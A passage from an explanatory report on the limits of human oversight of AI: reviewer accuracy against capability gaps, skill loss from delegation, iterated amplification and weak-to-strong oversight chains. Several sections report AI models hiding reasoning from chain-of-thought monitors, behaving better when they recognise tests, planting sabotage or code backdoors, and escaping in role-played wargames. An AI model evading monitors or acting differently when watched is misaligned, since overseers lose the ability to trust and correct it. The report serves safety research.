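On the gradient picture, the committee gets a clear warning while it is still right four times in five, because an increase from 18 mistakes to 38 is too large to blame on chance. On the threshold picture, a committee at a gap of 4 has about an even chance of making no mistakes, and one mistake in 200 would worry nobody, but after two more units of capability the committee is guessing.

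Disagreement between reviewers can be measured without an answer key, which makes it useful for value-laden choices. If two reviewers judge independently and each is right with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With w = 2, they disagree on 17% of pairs at a gap of 2, 31% at a gap of 4 and 43% at a gap of 6. With w = 0.2, they disagree on under 1% at a gap of 4 and 50% at a gap of 6. However, reviewers who fall for the same persuasive argument will agree, so an AI that became more persuasive could lower both accuracy and disagreement. Two people can also differ over how much the severity of an illness should count without either making a mistake, so a change in the disagreement rate is more informative than its level.

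Review times are harder to interpret. Reviewers usually slow down as the work gets more difficult, so if the limit is gradual, longer reviews would be an early sign of it. But reviewers may also give up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Their reviews get faster, just as they would if the work had become easier.

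The department could find a threshold more easily by deliberately widening the gap. It could give the same plans to trainees, or to experts with a tenth of the usual time, and repeat the test with each new AI model. If the trainees' accuracy fell sharply from one model to the next, the experts' accuracy might do the same a few models later. The experts might fail for different reasons, so this is only a guess, but it is more informative than their own perfect score.

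### Tests that could reveal a decline

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies that use AI to do AI research, and several of them would show whether oversight is keeping up. One is an oversight retrospective, in which a company takes a random sample of AI-written code, data analyses and training records and notes how people reviewed each item, what defects were found, how serious they were, and when they were found. If the amount of review stays the same and defects become more common, the work needs more oversight than it used to.

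The count of defects can mislead because it omits those nobody has found. Suppose AI-written code contains 100 defects every year. In the first year, reviewers find 80, users later find 15, and 5 stay hidden. In the second year, reviewers find 40, users again find 15, and 45 stay hidden. The count falls from 95 to 55, which looks like progress, although reviewers caught half as many. Recording when each defect was found gives a better clue, because the share of known defects that reviewers found before release falls from 84% to 73%.

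Retrospectives are also slow, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal doesn't name a defect rate at which a company should stop. The method is least useful for value-laden work, which has no set of correct answers to check against. Chan and colleagues note that even in a scientific paper, reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect, and defects may surface only long after publication.

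A company can avoid the wait by running a red-teaming experiment, in which it tells an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of the company's working environment and counts how many of the attempts its safeguards catch. Because the company ordered the sabotage, it knows about the flaws, even those its staff could never have found. The same method could work for a health budget, up to a point. Almost everyone would call a hidden line that closed the hospices a flaw once someone had pointed it out, but they might go on arguing about whether a hidden change to the weight for severity was one. Chan and colleagues caution that a model under orders may behave differently from one acting unprompted, and that a sealed environment is less realistic than the real one.

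People may also behave differently in tests. A committee that expects planted flaws will probably read more carefully than it does in routine reviews. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on oversight consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

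AI systems that recognise tests cause a more serious problem. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so tests may underestimate how often they misbehave in practice. Suppose a model cuts corners in 10% of its ordinary work, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate is 5%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 1%. The successor would appear five times better to the developer, even though it cuts corners just as often in ordinary work.

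This kind of awareness mainly undermines tests of the AI, but it can also affect tests of the overseer. If a model detected that its planted flaws were a test of the committee's skill, it could plant ones that are easy to find, and the committee would get a misleadingly high score. A department can reduce this risk by having people choose the flaws and using the AI only to hide them, but the test would then cover only flaws that people can think of.

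### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Tests have already detected one decline, in how well developers can monitor a model's reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

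OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This drop is good news if the monitoring works as well as before, but if Astra has become better at hiding misbehaviour, some of the drop could reflect missed cases.

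This is the kind of warning we would expect if the limit is gradual, because the developer measured a loss while its monitoring still worked in most cases. The loss concerns process evaluation, not people's ability to judge the answers. A comparison of two models also cannot show whether the next decline will be equally small.

### When the overseer gets worse

The capability gap widens when AI improves, and also when people lose skill or never acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this last possibility with 52 software developers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python programming library. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the skills a person needs to check an AI's code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's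 concepts.

The developers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, and on average they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. In three groups, people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking only conceptual questions or having the AI explain the code it had written, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, which included people who handed over the whole task, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. These averages are rough because each group was small, and people who chose to ask good questions may have been better learners anyway.

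Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. General experience may therefore offer little protection when the task is new. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests cannot show that AI caused the change.

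Shen and Tamkin measured how people learned a new skill over about an hour, but an overseer might worry more about losing an old one. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After twelve weeks of working with AI, they detected 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it. The sample is small, but the doctors had years of practice, and twelve weeks is a short time.

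In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI agents and adds that careless approval can reinforce itself, because approvals from users who had stopped paying attention could end up in the training data and teach the next model that the approved behaviour was fine.

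Some people who build these systems report similar changes in themselves. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, wrote in a 2026 statement quoted by Bodkin and colleagues that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research driven by models, and that they increasingly depend on the models even to perceive the world. An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

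Selsam's two losses, of the will to check and of the ability to check, call for different remedies. If researchers have lost only the will, a new rule or a frightening incident could get them checking again within a week. Lost ability takes much longer to restore, and people who have stopped checking have no chance to notice that they have lost it. Both remarks are anecdotal, and people who post about losing control of their work may not be typical of their colleagues.

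### A model of delegation and forgetting

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model in which this gradual forgetting leads to a sudden loss. It tracks human capability H, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full skill), and delegation D, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's capability K also runs from 0 to 1 and stays fixed within each run of the model. Human capability changes over time according to

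dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The change in skill equals learning minus forgetting. People learn at rate α, and only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the learning term includes (1 − D). Learning also depends on existing skill, because people build new skills on old ones, and it slows as they approach mastery. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. Forgetting happens at rate β and grows with the share of tasks delegated.

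A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K greater than H), and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy each other, so the model includes the average delegation in the population, D̄, and the strength of the social pressure, δ. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation spread slowly when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

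The equations form a loop. When people delegate more, they practise less and forget more. As their skill falls, the AI's advantage grows, which gives them a reason to delegate still more. With the paper's baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, a person with a skill of 0.8 keeps improving as long as they delegate less than about a quarter of their tasks. If they delegate half, they forget three times as fast as they learn.

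Park and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 people over 200 time steps. Individuals varied randomly, and the AI was unavailable 5% of the time. The team ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability and measured the average skill remaining at the end.

| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
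| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

People retain nearly three quarters less skill when the AI is at 0.90 than when it is at 0.85. But each row describes a separate population, and within any one of them the loss is gradual. A person who delegates everything loses about 3% of their skill per step, so losing half takes about 23 steps. In the terms used earlier, the failure is sharp in AI capability but gradual in calendar time. Regular tests without AI would reveal the loss long before the end, but a department that watched only the combined work of people and AI would miss it.

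In the model, requiring people to do some of their tasks without AI reduced the loss of skill. With K at 0.90, a 20% requirement raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct, but the population still ends up with less than a third of full skill. In practice, the AI-free tasks might be more useful as a measurement, because they would show managers what their staff could still do alone.

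### How far to trust the model

The model is based on little data. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields, including endoscopy and aviation, from a single figure for the decline in skill after a known period. They acknowledge that with one rate to adjust for each figure, the equation can fit any decline. The aviation figure comes from a study in which 38% of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator. Park and colleagues treated this as a 38% fall in the average pilot's skill.

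A larger test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted 102 scores well with only three adjustable parameters, but the test used internet use as a proxy for delegation, and almost all the data predate modern AI assistants. A slow decline in scores cannot show whether a sharp drop will follow. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis derived from their model.

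The position of the threshold is also in doubt. In the equations without random variation, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier drop, near 0.85, to noise in their simulation, which pushes individuals past the point of no return. But elsewhere in the paper, they report a threshold near 0.85 in both the equations and the simulation. The simulation also includes a setting for how many kinds of task the AI can do, which appears in neither equation.

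The starting point matters at least as much as the noise. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With γ and δ both at the baseline value of 0.5, delegation can fall only while H is greater than K + D. At K = 0.85, their skill would have to be above 0.95 to stop delegation from rising. Once they delegated more than 15% of their tasks, it would have to be above 1, which is impossible, and from this starting point they reach 15% before their skill is high enough. They would therefore lose their skill even without noise, while a population that started near full skill and delegated almost nothing would keep it. If real professions resemble the model at all, their thresholds probably differ depending on how skilled their members were when AI arrived.

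The claim that the loss is practically irreversible looks weaker still. Park and colleagues estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps to get back to half of full skill, even if the AI disappeared. But relearning speeds up as skill returns, and solving their learning equation gives about 92 steps. A sensitivity analysis in the same paper gives 78. On either of the lower figures, people could relearn in roughly the time it took them to forget, if they were willing to give up the AI and if teachers, textbooks and working examples had survived.

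The paper places real systems on the K scale by dividing each AI model's score on four professional and academic tests by an expert's score. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 0.86, and the newest model compared, from April 2025, 0.96. These models are old, and the scale cannot represent an AI that is better than the experts because the ratio stops at 1. Exam scores also overstate how well a system does a whole job. Taken literally, the scores imply that doctors and lawyers passed the threshold in 2023 or 2024 and have been losing their skills since. Testing doctors and lawyers without AI help could check this.

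If the loss works through a feedback loop, it might give some warning. Park and colleagues cite research on ecosystems, which often recover more slowly from small disturbances, and vary more, as they approach a tipping point. In a hospital, the equivalent might be doctors taking longer to regain their form at the start of each week without AI. Such signs would not help with a narrow evaluation limit that involves no feedback, where the AI's work becomes too difficult to judge. They may not help much with the simulated collapse either, since a random shock can push a population past the tipping point before any slowing becomes visible.

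### Understanding that people miss only in an emergency

A person's skill can decline steadily and then suddenly prove inadequate, because routine work rarely requires all of it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is why oversight often collapses at a threshold. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding of a task that a person must retain to oversee an AI's work meaningfully and answer for it. This is less than full professional skill. For example, a software developer can forget the exact commands of a programming language but must still know what the program has to guarantee and how it might fail.

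On an ordinary day, the AI makes up for whatever its user no longer understands, so the tests pass and the work goes out. When something unusual happens, the user has to work out which assumption failed, with little help from the AI, which may have caused the problem. Lin and colleagues add that a more accurate AI can make matters worse, because people learn from failures and a reliable system produces few of them.

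For example, suppose a hospital's staff start with a score of 100 on some scale of understanding and lose 5 points a year. Routine work with AI requires 20 points, and handling a serious fault requires 60. The staff fall below 60 after eight years, and nobody notices, because 60 is still far more than the routine work requires. If the first serious fault comes in the eleventh year, the hospital will seem to have lost its competence suddenly.

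The limit arrives suddenly in this example because there is only one kind of serious fault, but real faults vary. If some require 90 points, others 75 and others 60, the staff would fail to handle the hardest ones first, then more and more of the rest. A hospital that recorded its near misses could see this happening. The argument for a sharp threshold is therefore strongest where serious faults are rare and similarly difficult. Lin and colleagues argue for a position and don't report an experiment, so where the threshold lies for any real job remains unknown.

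Still, the argument gives a practical reason not to rely on routine results. Lin and colleagues propose regular checks of what people understand without AI, and Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits are a stricter version. The checks would have to resemble an emergency more than a normal day, like the engine failures pilots practise in a simulator.

### A decline that people see and accept

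Every test so far relies on the assumption that people who see a decline will act on it, which may be the weakest assumption if the limit is gradual. Suppose the health committee's accuracy falls by three points a year, and the department tests it on 200 pairs annually. A three-point drop is well within the range of chance, so the department can truthfully report each year that the score has not changed significantly since the last. After five years, accuracy has fallen by 15 points. Comparing each result with the first year's score would reveal the trend, but people tend to judge by what they have recently got used to.

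Competition can make people accept a decline even when they see it clearly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is getting cheaper much faster than human checking, because checking takes people's time. A company may then profit by using unchecked work, since it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. For example, a $100,000 review that prevents an expected $500,000 of harm is worth doing, but a company that would pay for only a tenth of that harm saves $50,000 on balance by skipping it. Companies also save money by giving junior work to AI, and so train fewer of the people who could check AI's work later. Catalini and colleagues derive this from an economic model, and the result would change if liability laws made companies pay for more of the harm.

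The decline in monitoring at OpenAI shows that a loss can occur even when people foresee it. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called the monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile". A little over a year later, the company measured a decline in its model Astra, published the finding and released the model. Astra uses an architecture called looped Transformers, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide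 standard.

Releasing Astra was not necessarily a mistake. OpenAI added more monitoring and reported better behaviour overall, and a company can reasonably give up some visibility in exchange for a safer model. But the same reasoning might justify each further small loss of visibility.

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano described where such a sequence might lead. He argued that AI will be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they can't. AI might reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer, or raise people's satisfaction with a health service without improving their health. For a while, people would really get richer, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether things were going well. By the time the harm was plain, people might no longer be able to correct it.

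The economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing an old problem, how to supervise agents who know more than their employers, and that the large economic literature on it gives little reason to expect disaster. That literature is somewhat reassuring, since patients do manage to employ surgeons. However, its models usually assume that the employer can eventually see whether the work went well, which is doubtful for value-laden choices.

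Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, that incentive would gradually weaken, without any AI seizing power. People who could see this happening might have less and less leverage to stop it.

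One answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with trustworthy AI systems could ask them to watch for a loss of human influence and help reverse it. This depends on whether people can tell a trustworthy adviser from a merely persuasive one. Another answer is that slow changes leave time for a political response. Aviation offers some support for this. Park and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to the effects of autopilots by recommending that pilots fly by hand more often. But a plane crash is public, and everyone agrees that it is bad. If each year's health budget gave slightly less priority to the dying, there would be no comparable event, and the people who approved the budgets might come to think the change was right.

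## Can weaker overseers supervise stronger AI one step at a time?

A health committee that can no longer judge AI-drafted budgets unaided could get help from an AI system it already trusts. With that help, it might be able to judge a slightly more capable system, and once it trusted that system, the committee could use it to judge a third. In this process, called bootstrapping, no single step has to cross a wide capability gap, even if the last system is far more capable than the people who started the chain. But one failed step can make every later judgment unreliable, and the overseers have to keep improving along with the systems they judge.

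### How iterated amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known design, iterated amplification. It starts with a person and an AI system that cannot yet answer hard questions. Christiano gives an example in his essay *Capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2016). The system doesn't know whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, so the person asks it easier questions about how to measure solubility and how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, and she concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble, which the system could not have told her alone.

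Next comes the training step. Developers train the system to give at once the answer that the person reached with its help. After enough questions of this kind, it can do alone what used to take a person and several copies of the system. The person then works with copies of the improved system on harder questions, and their answers become the training data for the next version. If this goes well, the person and her copies always stay slightly ahead of the system, which keeps catching up. (To save her time, the developers also train a second model to imitate her part of the work.)

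The design is attractive for choices that depend on values because it needs no outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person comparing two plans for a city's public transport. Copies of the system estimate the costs, forecast ridership, and look for groups that each plan would serve badly. The person decides how much each of these matters. Her values shape how she combines the answers, and the hope is that the system learns them as it learns to plan. A health committee could allocate a budget the same way, with one copy forecasting admissions and another listing the patients who would lose treatment. But the committee would see mostly summaries, so it could miss a harm it hadn't asked about.

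Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five mathematical tasks. In one, the same shuffle is applied repeatedly to 64 items, and the system has to work out where an item ends up. To find its position after eight shuffles, one copy finds its position after four, and another finds where an item starting from there goes after four more. The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers.

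A hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, so no people were involved. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described the method as a form of indirect human supervision that they had explored only in a preliminary way.

### What has to hold at every step

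A person working with several copies of the system must do better than one copy alone, but the improvement can be small. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the system can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues take encouragement from human organisations, which often outperform their individual members. Researchers can check whether the answers to a mathematical task have improved, but they would mostly have to assume improvement on a question such as how much a health budget should favour severe illness.

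Training must also pass on the person's judgement without distorting it. If a copy gets four shuffles right 99% of the time, its answer for eight shuffles, which depends on two correct answers, is right about 98% of the time. Even if each new version imitates its teachers perfectly, accuracy falls to 96% for sixteen shuffles, 92% for thirty-two and 85% for sixty-four. Christiano and colleagues saw a slight loss of this kind at each level of difficulty, though their system still learned the tasks. In a health budget, the equivalent might be a small shift in the weight the system gives to care for the dying, which every later version would inherit.

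Finally, someone must be able to notice if a new version has acquired aims of its own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant of amplification that adds regular checks, in which the person and her copies inspect the system as its training target changes. If amplification works, this combined overseer is more capable than the system it inspects. But if the copies don't help with some kind of question, the person is on her own in that domain and again less capable than the system.

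### How well weaker models oversee stronger ones

Engels and colleagues studied a riskier kind of chain, in which a trusted model oversees a more capable one and the more capable one then becomes the next overseer. They had language models play games in which an overseer, whom they call the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, whom they call the Houdini, from getting past it. Each model received one Elo score as overseer and another as opponent. The difference between the two players' scores gives the overseer's chance of winning:

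chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400))

Players with equal scores each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They looked at how skill in each role changed with general capability.

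They expected the three-part curve described earlier, where skill is flat, then rises, then flattens again. For example, a toddler can't win at chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer. In a simple counting game, the models' scores followed this pattern, levelling off once they had found the winning strategy. The results of the four oversight games were less uniform.

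| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success across a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of six | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who argues for the correct answer | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | Both roles improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
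| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve, opponents barely change | 9.4% |

The estimates assume that developers choose the best number of steps for each game, and they fall as the system at the end of the chain gets stronger. Debate's estimate of 51.7% is by far the highest but hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The Backdoor Code result is less discouraging than it looks, because although more capable models were more likely to produce a hidden change that worked, their working changes were no harder to spot.

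Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated how these chains would perform. The weakest and strongest models they tested were 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. Those models also date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived the overseer because they were instructed to. The capability scale is based on people's preferences between answers, so the ratings would stop measuring capability if people could no longer tell better answers from worse ones.

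### Why more steps can make things worse

It seems natural to divide a wide gap into as many small steps as possible. The formula shows why this can backfire. Suppose that both roles improve at the same rate as general capability, and that an overseer has an advantage of A points over an opponent of equal general capability. If the whole gap is D points and developers cross it in n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

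p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

For a gap of 400 points, the results are as follows.

| Number of steps | No advantage | 300-point advantage | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 82% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 80% |

An overseer with a 300-point advantage that tries to cross the 400-point gap in one step is still 100 points behind its opponent and wins 36% of the time. If developers take two steps, each overseer is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, but both have to win, which happens 41% of the time. With three steps, each overseer wins 72% of the time, and all three win only 38% of the time. Smaller steps make each contest easier, but an overseer's chance of winning can't rise above 85%, its chance against an equally capable opponent. The chance that every overseer wins therefore falls toward zero as the number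 of steps grows.

An overseer with no advantage wins at most half its contests, however small the step. Dividing the gap into two steps raises its chance of winning each one from 9% to 24%, but it now has to win both, so it would need about 30% at each step to match the original 9%.

Developers gain more from making the overseer's task easier than from choosing the best number of steps. A single step with a 600-point advantage succeeds nearly twice as often as the best chain of steps with a 300-point advantage. Engels and colleagues calculate that when the contest strongly favours the overseer, the ideal number of steps approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of the gap between the overseer and the AI, or about nine steps for a 1,500-point gap.

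The calculation may be too pessimistic because it gives the overseer only one contest at each step, while a developer could test a new system many times. If one check has a 36% chance of finding a hidden fault, five independent checks have an 89% chance of finding it. But it is hard to make checks independent when the checkers are copies of one model or were trained on the same data. The formula also treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that errors in a real chain could compound or partly cancel out.

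A company would also have to repeat the process with each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the risk by a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each round carries a 10% chance of permanent failure and a company runs two rounds a year, the half-life is a little over three years. If the chance is 1%, the half-life is about 34 years.

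### What happens when overseers stop improving

These calculations assume that a more capable model is also a better overseer, but that may stop being true at some point. Suppose the first overseer has its 300-point advantage, but more capable models are no better at oversight than it is. A single step across the 400-point gap still succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps, the first overseer has a 64% chance against the halfway system. If it succeeds, the halfway system takes over as overseer, but it is no better at the job, so its chance against the final system is still 36%. Both steps succeed only 23% of the time, and a chain of four steps succeeds 9% of the time.

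In an appendix, Engels and colleagues conclude that a single step is always best if the overseer has already reached the plateau when the chain begins. They don't work through a plateau that the chain reaches partway, and their estimates for the four games assume that there isn't one, but the same formula covers that case. If skill at oversight levels off 100 points above the starting overseer, two steps succeed 32% of the time, which is again worse than one. If it levels off at 200 points or more, two steps still succeed 41% of the time. In general, intermediate overseers can help up to the plateau, but any beyond it only add another chance to fail. The final step then has to cover a larger gap with each new generation of AI.

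Besides a plateau, a threshold can be a sharp limit on the size of each step, and this kind could help. In the toy formula from the start of the report, accuracy depends on the gap between the overseer and the AI, and falls to 75% at a gap of 5. Suppose a chain has to cover 20 units of capability and get one comparison right at every step. With a sharp limit (w = 0.2), five steps of 4 units succeed 98% of the time. With a gradual one (w = 2), the same five steps succeed 35% of the time, and no other step size does much better.

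So if the limit depends on the gap, bootstrapping works much better with a sharp threshold than with a gradual decline, as long as developers know where the threshold is. If they misjudge it slightly and take four steps of 5 units, the chance of success drops from 98% to 32%. With a gradual decline, the same mistake lowers the chance of success far less, but every chain is unreliable. If the overseers reach a plateau, no step size will get the chain past it.

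A plateau seems more likely for value-laden choices than for code. A more capable overseer can find more bugs in a program. It can also make better forecasts for a health budget, but it may know no more than its predecessor about what people would want after long reflection, because that information comes only from people.

### Could a minimum of competence be enough?

Paul Christiano has suggested that amplification may have no limit once the overseer's competence passes some threshold. Computers have a similar threshold. A machine that can carry out a few simple operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, and better hardware only makes it faster. In the same way, if people can answer simple questions well and split harder ones sensibly, a large enough team might be able to answer any question that any overseer could. On this view, people who began above the threshold would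 never reach the evaluation limit.

The simple questions would have to be safe as well as easy, since a clever message might persuade a member of the team to sabotage the work. Christiano hopes that breaking a question into simpler pieces would also remove the manipulation. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a careful person could read 100 million randomly generated questions without being persuaded to sabotage the work, but he wouldn't assume this for 10^30 questions. He thinks a dedicated team could test the assumption about 100 million.

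Some abilities are lost when a task is split among people. Someone who has learned French by ear can translate a sentence but can't explain how, so a team whose members each see only one fragment would translate it worse. Christiano is willing to lose such abilities, even if the team has to look up every word in a dictionary. The loss may be greater for choices that involve values, where people can object to a whole plan without objecting to any one part.

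In *Capability amplification*, Christiano names other places where the process might get stuck. In one example, thousands of people who have never seen calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for a single day. None has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the team, but someone would still have to write each sentence correctly. He admits this sounds hard.

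He also thinks the process might fail to learn what people value, since even a brilliant system might not learn it in a day's conversation. He doesn't consider this a serious obstacle, because a system with only a basic grasp of human values would still know that people want to avoid terrible outcomes and stay in control, and it could learn the rest later. He concedes that it might have to be very cautious, or else risk doing terrible things in the short term. If value is fragile, though, a basic grasp may not be enough even temporarily.

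In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe a similar threshold for debate judges. They argue that debate improves the judgment of people above the threshold, by helping them with facts and pointing out their biases, but worsens the judgment of people below it, who reward debaters for feeding their biases. Irving and Askell don't know whether people are above the threshold, but they think training might help, because some amateurs have become remarkably good at forecasting world events through careful practice.

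Irving and Askell also mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about voting that shows how sharp such a minimum could be. Suppose many people independently judge the same pair of plans, and the majority decides.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 101 judges is right | Majority of 1,001 judges is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

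A small difference in individual accuracy makes an enormous difference to the accuracy of a large group. If people's judgement only declines towards guessing, a large group can still reach a good verdict when each member is only slightly better than chance. But if AI systems learn to mislead people so well that they choose the worse plan more often than not, a larger group is more likely to choose it. These effects assume that people make mistakes independently, and a thousand people who read the same misleading argument may judge little better than one.

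### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised doubts about iterated amplification in 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that if thousands of kind people each carry out one small operation in a giant computation, without knowing what it is for, their kindness has no effect on the result. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, who produces fluent Chinese by following rules for symbols he can't read, and so couldn't use the room to order a meal he likes.

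Christiano replied that his plan relied on avoiding the particular kinds of optimisation that he thought produce bad aims, not on the idea that good parts make a good whole. He wanted to start with weak systems free of such optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. The plan requires someone to recognise harmful optimisation when it appears, and Christiano agreed that a team of well-meaning members could still produce it.

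Yudkowsky also doubted that a crowd of limited thinkers could do work that none of them understood. He imagined workers who each have only one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra in that time. He couldn't see how they would invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks, unless they operated a machine that did the thinking without understanding it themselves. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simpler tasks.

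Another of Yudkowsky's objections concerns choices that can't be checked against a known right answer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could improve by training on the results of its own searches because every game ended in a win or a loss. Without such a result, a system that improves by thinking for longer can get no further than the opinion it would eventually settle on, and it has no way to check whether that opinion is right. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than a person who thinks for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

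For value-laden choices, this ceiling is less of a problem than it sounds, because overseers are trying to reach the verdict that much longer reflection would produce. But thousands of short, separate judgements may not lead to the same verdict as one person's long reflection. The experiments with shuffles can't show whether they would, because the way to combine the pieces was known in advance.

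Yudkowsky worried most about copies that are nearly perfect. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending signals to mobile phones. A copy that merely passes for a trustworthy person might have many hidden behaviours that an exact copy would lack. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect copies. He hoped that a more capable overseer could examine the weaker system's internal workings for hidden purposes, and that developers could find ways to prevent rare but disastrous behaviour. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

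Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much the objections proved. To Yudkowsky, they suggested that the method couldn't produce a powerful, trustworthy AI unless developers already had one. Christiano accepted most of them as real difficulties but thought other approaches would face the same ones. He also told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. The shuffle experiments took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

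### Jan Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

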